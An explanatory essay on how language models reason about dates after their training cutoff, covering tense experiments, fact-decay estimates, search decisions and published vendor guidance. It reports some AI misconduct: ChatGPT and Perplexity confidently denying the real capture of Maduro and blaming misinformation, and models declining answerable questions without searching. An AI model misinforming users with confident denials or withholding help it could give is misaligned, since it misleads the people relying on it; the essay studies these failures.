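The researchers first measured the tense year in 13 base models whose training data ended between 2020 and 2023. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one year early in six, two years early in two, and one year late in one. The average error was about 10 months, compared with 2.7 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which is designed to find the best-matching version of Wikipedia, not the end of the data.

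The tense year comes from the statistics of the training text. OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, was trained in two stages on different collections of text. The tense years of its two sizes were 2021 and 2022 after the first stage, and 2023 and 2024 after the second. Simple counts of which verbs appear with which years in the two collections shifted in the same direction.

The year a model states comes from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the smaller OLMo 2 gave answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten wordings. Afterward, it answered 2023 to all ten, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without examples containing numbers of 1000 or above, the answers still agreed, but on 2021. Learning to follow instructions thus makes the answers consistent, and the dates in the examples help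 determine the year.

Next, van Adrichem and colleagues tried to move both notions to a new year. In one experiment, they added a constant to every number between 1000 and 9999 in the fine-tuning examples, so a shift of 200 turned 2023 into 2223. They trained eight models this way, each with a different target year. They also tried giving the current year in a system prompt and editing the weights directly.

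| Method, on the smaller OLMo 2 | Stated year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, after fine-tuning with such prompts | On target for 94.6% of 351 years | On target for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year of all 8 targets | On target for 1 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | On target for all 8 | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at the tense year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all 8 targets |

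The shifted fine-tuning could move the tense year forward by nearly three decades, but not by two centuries, and barely moved it backward. For the four past targets, from 1988 to 2017, the tense year was always 2020. It matched the target of 2029 exactly, was within a year of 2041, and was 2050 for a target of 2058, but it was only 2022 for a target of 2223.

The two notions also depend on different parts of the model. In the larger OLMo 2, the researchers found that a single direction in the internal activity at the year's last token controls the tense. Copying its value from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another changed the verb to match the first year. They found no comparable place for the stated year, because the parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question.

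Most of these experiments used a model with one billion weights, so larger models might do better. When the researchers tried the system prompt on other models, Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and used matching verbs for 53 percent of the target years. No other model reached 40 percent on the verbs, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 1 percent even though it also stated the right year every time.

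The study did not cover events, and "In 2025 there" is a narrow test of how a model handles time. Still, it suggests how one reply could give the date as December 2026 and then say that Brazil "will vote" in October. Putting the date in the system prompt may not prevent this. It would be sensible for the model to compare the dates explicitly before it answers. For example, if the runoff was due on October 25 and today is December 5, the vote is over. Whether this step corrects the verb tense is untested.

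### The chance that an office has changed hands

Once the model has an estimate of the gap, it can work out how likely an answer is to have changed. The simplest approach assumes that changes come at a constant rate. If people hold an office for *T* years on average, the chance that the same person still holds it after *t* years is exp(−*t*/*T*). Take an average of five years, as an illustration, and the nine-month gap from above:

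exp(−0.75/5) = exp(−0.15) ≈ 0.86

The name in the training data is therefore still correct about 86 percent of the time. But a table of twenty heads of government would contain about three outdated names on average, and if the changes are independent, the chance that all twenty are current is exp(−3), or 5 percent.

A known election in the gap changes the estimate. If, for illustration, incumbents win 60 percent of the time, the chance that the holder survives both the ordinary risks and the vote is 0.86 × 0.60 ≈ 0.52. This is slightly too low because the five-year average already includes people who left after losing an election, so the calculation counts some defeats twice. If elections were the only way to lose the office, the answer would be 60 percent, so the true figure is probably between the two. An incumbent who cannot stand again needs a separate calculation.

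Brazil's new presidential term begins on January 5, 2027, so Lula is still president in December 2026 whoever won the October election. A model without the election result can therefore name the president with confidence, but not the winner. If it applied the 52 percent to both questions, it would hedge unnecessarily about who is president.

The result also depends on when the gap starts. If a model's knowledge of a subject ends nine months before the stated cutoff, as GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of the news seems to, then 18 months have passed, not nine. The chance that the same person still holds an office, if there has been no election, falls from 86 percent to exp(−0.3), or 74 percent.

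*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested the constant-rate formula on heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, taking each post's rate of change from its history before the cutoff. In random pairs of questions where only one answer had changed since the cutoff, the formula rated that question as riskier 71 percent of the time. Methods based on the model's confidence or consistency did so 49 to 56 percent of the time, which is about chance. A model can recall a former prime minister as fluently as a current one, so a lack of doubt is weak evidence that the name is still current.

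Models may still contain useful information about time that their answers do not reflect. Researchers reported in 2024 that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations could distinguish past events from future ones. Elbadry and colleagues trained a similar classifier to detect whether an answer had changed after the cutoff. Across six models with up to 9 billion weights, it ranked the pairs correctly 80 to 93 percent of the time. It reached 78 percent for posts with no recorded change before the cutoff, where the formula has no past changes to use.

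This result is surprising because the training data should not contain the changes themselves. Elbadry and colleagues do not establish which aspects of training produce the signal. The signal was strongest for facts that often appear with dates in a large public collection of training text, so the models may be picking up patterns in how long people hold a post. Their experiments also suggest that the models do not use this signal when they answer.

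### Fast-changing and fixed facts

How long a fact stays current varies widely, and who holds an office falls somewhere in the middle. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, divide questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". The chemical symbol for gold belongs in "never", and the leader of an Olympic medal table during the Games belongs near "within an hour". Facts in medical records vary in a similar way. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) describes a system that learns from data how long each kind of fact stays current. In its example of a cancer patient, a blood pressure reading stays current for 4 days, a course of treatment for 98 days and a gene test for 3,847 days.

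The table puts these lifetimes into the constant-rate formula. The second gap, 22 months, is that of Claude Haiku 4.5 in December 2026.

| Fact | Typical lifetime | Unchanged after 9 months | Unchanged after 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 4 days | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Cancer treatment | 98 days | 6% | 0.1% |
| Holder of an office | 5 years | 86% | 69% |
| Result of a gene test | 3,847 days | 93% | 84% |
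| Chemical symbol for gold | no limit | 100% | 100% |

The figure for the gene test shows a weakness of the method. The system learns lifetimes from how often new records replace old ones, so even a nearly permanent fact can get a finite lifetime and appear to decay. For facts that are fixed by nature or because they are in the past, such as the winner of Brazil's 2022 election, the model should ignore the gap.

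The rate of change can also vary. The Olympic medal table does not change between Games, and an office is much more likely to change hands around an election. Piryani and colleagues tested whether models account for such circumstances. The best of six models, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for 52 percent of questions without context, or 79 percent if a neighbouring class also counted. The researchers then gave it the same question in two situations that called for different classes. It was right more than 45 percent of the time in each situation, but right in both only 15 percent of the time. If its successes in the two situations were independent, it would have been right in both about 21 percent of the time, so it seems to have chosen the same class for both too often.

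Some of these errors may be in the answer key. Another language model, Llama 3.3, supplied the classes, and human annotators agreed with 76 percent of them in a sample. The models are also well behind those of late 2026. A current model would probably classify more questions correctly, but it would still need to detect that an event such as an election had made change faster than usual.

### Silence in the last months of data

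A model may have no record of a prime minister's resignation shortly before the cutoff, even if it happened, because much of the writing about those months came too late for the training data. The absence of a record is therefore weaker evidence against a resignation than it looks.

The model should take more reassurance from finding no report of a change when the data was likely to contain one. With the five-year average, the chance that an office changed hands in the last three months before the cutoff is about 5 percent. If the data would clearly report such a change 90 percent of the time, which is plausible for the leader of a large country, finding no report lowers that chance to about 0.5 percent. If the data would clearly report it only half the time, as might be true for the chair of a small organisation, the chance falls only to about 2.5 percent.

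Thin coverage of the final months in its training data can also lead a model to place its own cutoff too early. The base models' tense years were mostly too early, and *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found chat models that named cutoffs a year or more too early. A model that has to guess its cutoff should therefore choose a date somewhat later than its knowledge suggests before adding the months of use.

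A lack of reports is no evidence about whether something happened after the cutoff, because the data would contain no reports either way. A model with data up to June 2026 has no report of either Lula or Bolsonaro winning Brazil's October 2026 presidential election, and the absence of one report doesn't make the other result more likely.

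## Deciding whether to search

A model whose training data ends in June 2026 can learn who won Brazil's October runoff only by looking it up. If it has a search tool, it has to choose for each question between searching and answering from memory. Searches take time, cost money and sometimes return misleading pages, so the model should search only when

chance that memory is wrong × cost of the error > cost of the search

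The burden of searching and the harm from a wrong answer need the same unit, such as seconds of the user's time. The table applies the rule to several questions, assuming that a search adds 10 seconds and that a user who relies on a wrong answer usually loses 10 minutes. The 14 percent is the earlier estimate for an office after nine months without an election, and the other figures are illustrations.

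| Question | Chance that memory is wrong | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds an office, for a letter | 14% | 600 s | 84 s | Yes |
| Who holds the office, in idle chat | 14% | 30 s | 4 s | No |
| Who won the Brazilian runoff | 50% | 600 s | 300 s | Yes |
| Chemical symbol for gold | 0.1% | 600 s | 0.6 s | No |
| Birthday of a little-known person | 80% | 600 s | 480 s | Yes |

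A person's birthday is as fixed as the chemical symbol for gold, but a model may never have learned it. When the model estimates its chance of error, it therefore has to account for poor memory as well as the possibility that the fact has changed.

With these figures, a search is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 10/600, or 1.7 percent. For an office that changes hands every five years on average, the chance of error reaches that level about a month after the model's knowledge cutoff. Since developers release models months after the cutoff, a model should search for nearly every officeholder whose name matters to the user.

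The rule assumes that a search corrects wrong answers and leaves right ones alone. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Call or Not to Call* by scoring each answer with and without a search. One task was to describe 500 people, places and other subjects from real chat logs. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44 percent of the descriptions that were weak without it, but made 32 percent of the accurate ones worse.

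Let *p* be the chance that memory is wrong, *s* the chance that a search repairs a wrong answer and *h* the chance that it spoils a right one. A search reduces errors when *p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *h*. For the officeholder, with *p* = 0.14 and *s* = 0.97, it reduces errors as long as it spoils fewer than about 16 percent of right answers. It should stay below that rate, since many current pages give the name. With the rates for GPT-OSS's descriptions, the same search would introduce more errors than it fixed.

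### The capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, *Wired* asked four AI products why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes two of the replies.

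ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It said that Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had caused confusion. Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It also blamed misinformation for any contrary claims.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake. The raid was only a few hours old, too recent to be in any training data, so their answers almost certainly came from a search. ChatGPT's reply shows no sign of a search. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". Such a flag can lead a product to use less computation and answer from old data.

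The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, the center reports in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center concludes that inconsistent decisions about when to search caused the earlier error, not stale training data. Companies save time and money by having an automatic system decide which questions need a search, but they don't disclose how these systems work.

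The diagnosis is plausible, but one repeat two days later can't confirm it. News coverage had grown in the meantime, and OpenAI may have changed something. Marcus got a correct answer a couple of hours after *Wired*'s test and suspected a patch. Asking the question many times on the same morning would have tested inconsistency better.

*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center disagreed, arguing that a product advertised with live search is defective if it doesn't search when asked a plain question about current events. Marcus blames the models themselves, which he thinks have no stable picture of the world that they can revise.

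The Tow Center is right about the product, since OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT will choose when to search. *Wired*'s explanation is also incomplete. The training data of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024, which explains why the model had no record of the raid but not why it denied that the raid had happened. Even without a search, the model could have answered that it had no information about January 2026.

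### What a trigger rate leaves out

Developers can measure how often a model searches when it should. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about candidates, voting procedures, polling, dates and key races, each in three versions, making over 600 prompts. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 searched on 92 percent of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95 percent.

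Anthropic concludes that people who ask about the midterms consistently get up-to-date information. The search rates alone don't show this, because a model can search with a poor query, open an old page or misread a good one. They don't measure needless searches either, since a model that searched before every reply would score 100 percent. The published examples also obviously need a search, such as a request for the "current field of 2026 midterm candidates".

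An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that a model's search rate can reveal little about how well it chooses when to search. On the description task, GPT-5.5 searched for 32 percent of the subjects, close to the ideal 39 percent, but it often chose the wrong ones. Its accuracy score was 0.85, the same as when it never searched, while ideal choices would have scored 0.94. The ideal score is somewhat inflated because it uses the better of two answers in hindsight, even when that answer was better by luck.

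### Too few searches and too many

A test needs some questions that call for a search and some that don't, so that it catches both missed searches and needless ones. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) used 200 questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 percent of the news questions and only 1 percent of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20 percent of the news questions, although 38 of its 39 searches led to a correct answer. On most of the news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information."

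The comparison is not entirely fair. Mistral Small and Grok had an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, which GPT-5 mini did not receive because of a fault in the test software. The models are also small or old by late-2026 standards. Still, Mistral Small's behaviour shows that a model can recognise a gap in its knowledge and not search. A model with a search tool should normally use it before giving up on a settled fact.

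Other models search too much. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concerned the future, contained a false premise or left out essential information. Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent but lowered correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. It also doubled the computation used per correct response.

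Searching can make it harder for a model to abstain, because people write far more about what they know than about what nobody knows. Only 13 to 22 percent of the pages models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. When all the relevant evidence indicated this, models abstained 89 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 16 to 20 percent when none of it did. A search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup returns many pages about football, and a model can easily put together an answer from them. A model that first checked whether the matter was settled would avoid this search.

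Training can also encourage needless searches. *AdaSearch* (2025) examined Search-R1, a method that trains a model to use search by rewarding correct final answers. The resulting model searched on every question, even those it could answer from memory. Such a reward increases when a search leads to a correct answer but includes no penalty for searching, so training doesn't discourage unnecessary searches.

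Developers can also put a search rule in the system prompt. An unofficial copy of one prompt, published by elvec1o in *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, includes an instruction to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, even when the model is confident. An earlier leaked prompt, which PPC Land describes, included an instruction never to search for timeless or stable facts. Both rules depend on the kind of fact, which is sensible because a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is out of date. Outsiders cannot easily check which rule is in force because Anthropic's published prompts omit the search guidelines, as the software developer Simon Willison found.

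### Questions that conceal their dependence on time

Words such as "current" or "2026" make a model more likely to search. On Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news questions, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98 to 99 percent of those with such a cue and 77 to 82 percent of those without. Mistral Small's rates were 34 and 2 percent. A model may not think about time unless the wording prompts it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) studied tasks in which the passage of time should have affected whether a model used a tool, and found words about time in under 15 percent of the reasoning that Qwen3 models wrote.

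Some requests depend on a fact that has changed but don't mention it. The computer scientist Tony Hoare died on March 5, 2026. An editor who later asks for veteran British computer scientists to write a foreword needs to know this, but has no reason to ask whether Hoare is alive. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested models on such cases. They collected deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' cutoffs. For each, they wrote direct questions about whether the person was still alive or in office, and indirect questions seeking recommendations that the person would once have fitted.

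An indirect question was kept only if the model, with search off, recommended the person in all three attempts. If it then left the person out with search on, it had probably discovered the change. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was on indirect questions than on direct ones. Each figure is the median across models using their developers' own search tools.

| Type of change | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
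|---|---|---|
| Death | 40.5 points | 27.5 points |
| End of a term in office | 18.7 points | 15.0 points |

Phukan and colleagues then gave every model the same search tool and logged its queries. The system prompt included the date, the model's cutoff, and a request to search before any potentially time-sensitive answer. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, at least three quarters of the failures to account for a death involved no search that could have revealed it. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search on 68 percent of these requests, but when it searched at least twice, it was right 79 percent of the time. The models had enough information to recognize that their knowledge was old, but often didn't apply it when asked for recommendations.

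More reasoning usually improved accuracy, mainly because it led to more searches. With the shared tool, GPT-5.4 answered 35.5 percent of the indirect questions about deaths correctly at low reasoning effort and 94.5 percent at high effort. Kimi K2.6 scored 78.5 percent at both levels.

Checking every assumption would take a long time, since each name that fails a check needs a replacement, which must also be checked. Phukan and colleagues suggest considering the chance that an assumption no longer holds together with its importance to the answer, which is close to the rule above. Suppose a model recommends five people to write a foreword, and each has a 2 percent chance of having died since the model's knowledge cutoff. The chance that at least one has died is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. Inviting a dead person would be a bad mistake, so five quick searches are worthwhile.

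A model can apply this by working out what must be true for its answer to be useful. For example, a speaker must be alive, a signatory must still hold office, and a museum must be open. This method will still miss some changes. In another example from the paper, a wildlife reserve is open but a drought has driven the animals elsewhere, so a model that checks only the opening hours would still recommend it.

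### Old pages and breaking news

Once a model searches, it has to judge whether the pages are recent enough. A page from October 5 reports that Flávio Bolsonaro is ahead of Lula, and one from October 20 describes the runoff as upcoming. Both can be accurate, but only a page written after the vote can report who won. The model should therefore compare each page's date with the date the matter was settled.

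The choice of query also matters. Phukan and colleagues found that some models searched for a person's recent activities instead of asking whether the person was still alive or in office. Such searches often returned reports from before the person died or left office, which made the old fact look current. Anne Hidalgo left office as mayor of Paris in March 2026, so "Is Anne Hidalgo still mayor of Paris?" is a safer query than "Anne Hidalgo Paris policy".

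Reading more pages does not necessarily help. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested questions about facts that had been updated, with the latest version always in the supplied text. When the text grew from 64 to 512 tokens, the model lost a net 10 correct answers on 74 questions where an older version was also present, and 3 on 26 questions where it was not. These losses are similar in proportion, about 14 and 12 percent, so the additional text may have been distracting in itself, although the paper emphasises the competition between versions.

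Even pages published today can be wrong about breaking news. US forces did capture Maduro, but many of the pictures that circulated were fake. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that forged photographs of him under armed guard spread before the US government had released any official image. PolitiFact found that clips of supposed celebrations in Venezuela contained disappearing objects and inaccurate flags. A model that searched that morning could have reported that President Trump had announced the capture, stated the time of the latest report, and left out details supported only by unverified images.

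### When a page contradicts memory

When a model remembers one officeholder and a page names another, the model may follow either. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments on such conflicts, which had very different results. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped a name in the supplied passage, models kept the answer from memory 47 percent of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) supplied fluent text that contradicted the models' memory, models followed the text 96 percent of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. But a false page can also be fluent, and *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) warns that a model can follow a retrieved text without detecting that it conflicts with memory.

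The model should take into account how likely the fact was to change. Suppose a page correctly names a new officeholder 98 percent of the time when there is one, and wrongly names a new one 2 percent of the time when there isn't. With a 14 percent prior chance of change, the probability that the page is right is

(0.14 × 0.98) / (0.14 × 0.98 + 0.86 × 0.02) ≈ 0.89

If a second independent page agrees, the chance that the first is right rises to over 99 percent. If a page with the same error rate gave a new chemical symbol for gold, the chance that it was right would be close to zero, because the prior chance that the symbol had changed is close to zero. The model should therefore usually believe a recent page about who holds an office over its own memory, but not a page that contradicts a fixed fact.

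A model sometimes gives an outdated answer even though its weights contain the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes such cases in four open models. Adding the date to the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61 to 81 percent of them. The researchers could not reliably predict which questions would get the outdated answer, so a search is still safer when the answer matters.

Laws and regulations are harder because an old version remains correct for the period it covered. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. GPT-5.2 averaged 35.4 percent from memory, 57.1 percent with documents found by searching the collection and 68.5 percent with the correct documents supplied. The last score was the best of any of the nine models, but still almost a third short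 of a perfect score. Even with the correct documents, the model had to work out which version applied on the date in question.

The search also often missed some of the amendments because it matched the subject of a question and not its date. When asked to put a series of legal changes in order, GPT-5.2 scored 66.2 percent with the full documents and 31.4 percent with the search results.

In the hardest task, Sobhani and colleagues added a false statement about the law to the prompt. No model scored above 28 percent, even when the prompt also contained the correct text. This suggests that a confident false statement from a user or a web page can mislead a model that also has the right source. It is weaker evidence for the paper's summary, which describes models as trusting their own memory over the documents, because the conflicting texts were both in the prompt.

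### When search fails or is off

A search can fail in several ways, and the user needs to know which. If the product has no search tool, the AI should say that it can't look the matter up and tell the user where to do so. If the tool returned an error, the AI should report the error, because another attempt may work. If the search worked but returned only old pages, it helps to give the date of the newest one, as in "The latest report I found is from October 20, before the runoff." If recent pages disagree, the AI can give each version with its source and date.

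It is misleading for a model to say "I found no reports of a result" if it hasn't searched, because this implies that it has. Even a search that finds nothing proves little unless its results cover the right dates. If a model searches in December and finds nothing about the Brazilian result, it should treat a bad query or a faulty search tool as a more likely explanation than the vote not having taken place.

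Models may need to be told explicitly that they can decline to answer. When Xie and colleagues told six models that abstaining was a valid response, correct abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2 to 60.2 percent on average. Accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly, from 71.4 to 69.9 percent.

In one of its published system prompts, Anthropic describes an event after the model's cutoff and warns that things may have changed since. It tells Claude to check for newer information if it can search, and otherwise to suggest that the user check Anthropic's website. The same instruction would suit the Brazilian election, with the electoral court's website in place of Anthropic's.

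## Wording an answer that cannot be checked

When a user asks in December who won the Brazilian runoff, a model that can't search still has to answer. It can't get better information, so the value of its reply depends on the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published instructions on how their models should word such answers.

### Anthropic's cutoff passage

*System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the instructions Anthropic places before conversations on its website and in its phone apps. In the last passage, Anthropic gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of June 2026 and asks Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026" would when talking to someone from today. A placeholder supplies today's date.

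A well-read journalist who left in June for a research station without news and came back on December 5 would know that Brazil had voted, because she knew the dates before she left. She would not know who won. She would not make up a vote share, or begin every remark about Brazil by warning people that she had been away.

The rest of the passage covers particular situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic asks of Claude | Example in December 2026 |
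|---|---|---|
| An event that may be later than the cutoff | Say that it often can't know either way | Who won the runoff |
| Current news, or a fact such as who holds an office | Give the latest information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated, point to web search | Brazil's finance minister |
| A specific name, figure or link that it can't verify | Say so when stating it | A party's membership in June |
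| Something it has no real basis for | Say that it doesn't know | The vote share in the runoff |
| A claim about events after June that it can't verify | Neither confirm nor deny it | A remark that the minister has resigned |

Anthropic also wants Claude to mention the cutoff only when it is relevant, but to speak up wherever newer events could have made its knowledge outdated. These instructions conflict if taken literally, because almost anything the model knows about living people, companies or prices could be outdated, and it would have to attach a warning to most of its sentences. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic asks for brief caveats, which favours a looser reading in which Claude mentions the age of its information when a change is likely enough to matter to the user.

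Asked who is president of Brazil, an AI following the instruction for officeholders would say something like "Lula, though this may be outdated". This warning omits that the name is fairly safe until the term ends on January 5. A better reply is "Lula is president until January 5. I don't have the result of October's election, which decides who takes office then."

The advice to use web search depends on the product. People who use Anthropic's apps can turn search on in the settings, but another company's product may have no such setting, and that company has to write its own instructions. Users of Anthropic's apps can also switch models mid-conversation, so an earlier reply that gives the cutoff as February 2025 may be a correct answer from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic warns Claude about this.

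### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

OpenAI (2025) gives a rule of thumb for uncertainty in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It should be more explicit when it is less sure and when a mistake would do more harm.

OpenAI lists outdated information and predictions of the future as separate causes of uncertainty, which matches the difference between settled facts and open questions. It puts private information in another group, with subjective experiences, where the nature of the world rules out a definitive answer. But many private facts do have a definitive answer that someone knows, such as how a person's cousin voted, which the cousin knows.

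The section also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. OpenAI attaches no numbers to the ranking, but an illustration shows what it implies. Suppose the five outcomes score 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points. If the model's best answer is right with probability *p*, the average scores are:

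confident answer: *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

hedged answer: 0.8*p* − (1 − *p*) = 1.8*p* − 1

A hedged answer scores better on average than no answer when *p* is above 1/1.8, or about 56 percent. A confident answer scores better on average than a hedged one when 4*p* − 3 > 1.8*p* − 1, which is true when *p* is above about 91 percent. OpenAI's ranking, with these points, therefore produces two thresholds, while Kalai and colleagues' penalty produces only one, between answering and declining.

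| Answer | Chance that it is right | Confident | Hedged | None | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lula won the runoff | 55% | −0.80 | −0.01 | 0 | None, narrowly |
| The officeholder named nine months ago | 86% | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0 | Hedged |
| The chemical symbol for gold | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | Confident |

The ranking has no category for partial answers. A reply such as "The vote is over, but I don't have the result" would count as no answer, although it gives the user a true fact that "I don't know" omits.

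By default, OpenAI wants ordinary language such as "I think" or "if my information is up to date", and no percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. It wants uncertain quantities given as round numbers or ranges. In one example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a fixed calculation produces from a text, so it is a settled fact that nobody can guess. OpenAI approves of the AI saying it is unsure and recommending a tool for the calculation. It rejects a wrong hash even when the answer begins with "I believe", and considers the same hash without those words worse.

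In another example, OpenAI rejects the reply that Paraguay's population is "currently 6,109,644, according to the 2022 national census", because the figure is probably out of date, and prefers one from a web search. A model without search could avoid most of the problem by dropping "currently" and writing that the 2022 census counted about 6.1 million people, which remains true even as the population changes.

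OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later update to the document, on August 18, 2026, which clarified how models should treat "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". An unsupported premise can still be true. If a user mentions Lula's election victory in December, a model whose data ends in June has no evidence for it, but the victory is real. A model that treats every unsupported premise as false will end up denying real events.

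A larger revision followed on October 29. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The 2025 rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's aims, though a weaker guide to the phrases it prefers.

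The models only partly meet these aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target and lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques. In tests published alongside the article, OpenAI put GPT-5.4 Thinking's compliance at 87 percent across all the subjects in the Spec.

### Abstain, give a date or give a probability

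A model that can't look up a fact can abstain, give the last answer it knew with its date, or estimate how likely each answer is.

Abstention suits facts for which the model has no basis for an answer, such as a vote share or a stranger's birthday. Any figure it supplied would be made up, and a reader can remember even a hedged figure or copy it into a document without the hedge. But abstaining can withhold useful knowledge. A model that lacks the Brazilian result can still give the date of the vote, the expected candidates and the body that publishes the count.

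A dated answer suits conditions that last, such as who runs a company or how many people live in a city. OpenAI's examples include a baseball roster introduced with "As of August 2023". The date makes it easier for a reader who knows of a later change to correct the answer. But a date alone doesn't tell the reader how likely the answer is to be out of date. A name from June is probably still correct for a judge with a life appointment, but a prime minister who faced an election in September may have a chance of still being in office near the 52 percent worked out earlier. The model should mention the election along with the name.

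This policy works less well for single events, because they have no last known answer. For the Brazilian runoff, the closest substitute is a poll from before the cutoff. "As of June, Lula was leading" would answer a different question, and a hurried reader could mistake it for the result.

A probability helps someone who has to act before they can look the answer up. Suppose a newsletter editor on a flight without internet has two half-written articles, one for each possible winner. An estimate of 55 percent for Lula is enough to decide which article to finish first, since the editor can still switch after landing, but it is far too low to justify printing the headline. The estimate would be almost useless if the editor could check the result in ten seconds.

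Anthropic's passage doesn't mention probabilities. It rules out guessing where Claude has no real basis, but polls and past elections are a basis, so an estimate labelled as one seems compatible with it. OpenAI's default against percentages also doesn't apply when a user asks for one. The best general approach is probably to decline to state the result, add any dated knowledge that helps, and offer a probability only if the user needs to decide something or asks for a guess.

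### What forecasting skill shows

The case for giving probabilities depends on whether a model's estimates are any good. The best evidence comes from forecasting contests on open questions. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems, also scored as a team, on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

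Some of this skill should carry over to settled facts. A model with data up to June that is asked in December who won an October election has to weigh the same polls and precedents as a forecaster in June. As with the covered coin, the odds don't change for a model that has learned nothing new, even though somebody else knows the answer.

But systems in forecasting contests can usually read current news, while a model without search has only what it learned before its cutoff. Developers also build those systems for forecasting and often combine several attempts at each question, whereas a chat model may answer immediately. Skill also makes little difference on some questions. If Lula's chance really was 55 percent, an estimate of 55 percent has an average Brier score of 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent.

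A less obvious difference is that the outcome can affect which questions people ask. Contest organisers write their questions before anyone knows the answer. Users ask about settled matters afterwards, often because something has happened. Suppose a minister had a 5 percent chance of resigning since the cutoff, and people are ten times as likely to ask "Has she resigned?" if she has. The chance that she resigned, given that somebody asks, is then

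(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.34

A skilled forecaster who ignored this would answer 5 percent, which is far too low. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and rumours can prompt the same question when nobody has resigned. Still, a good record on open questions doesn't show that a model can make this adjustment.

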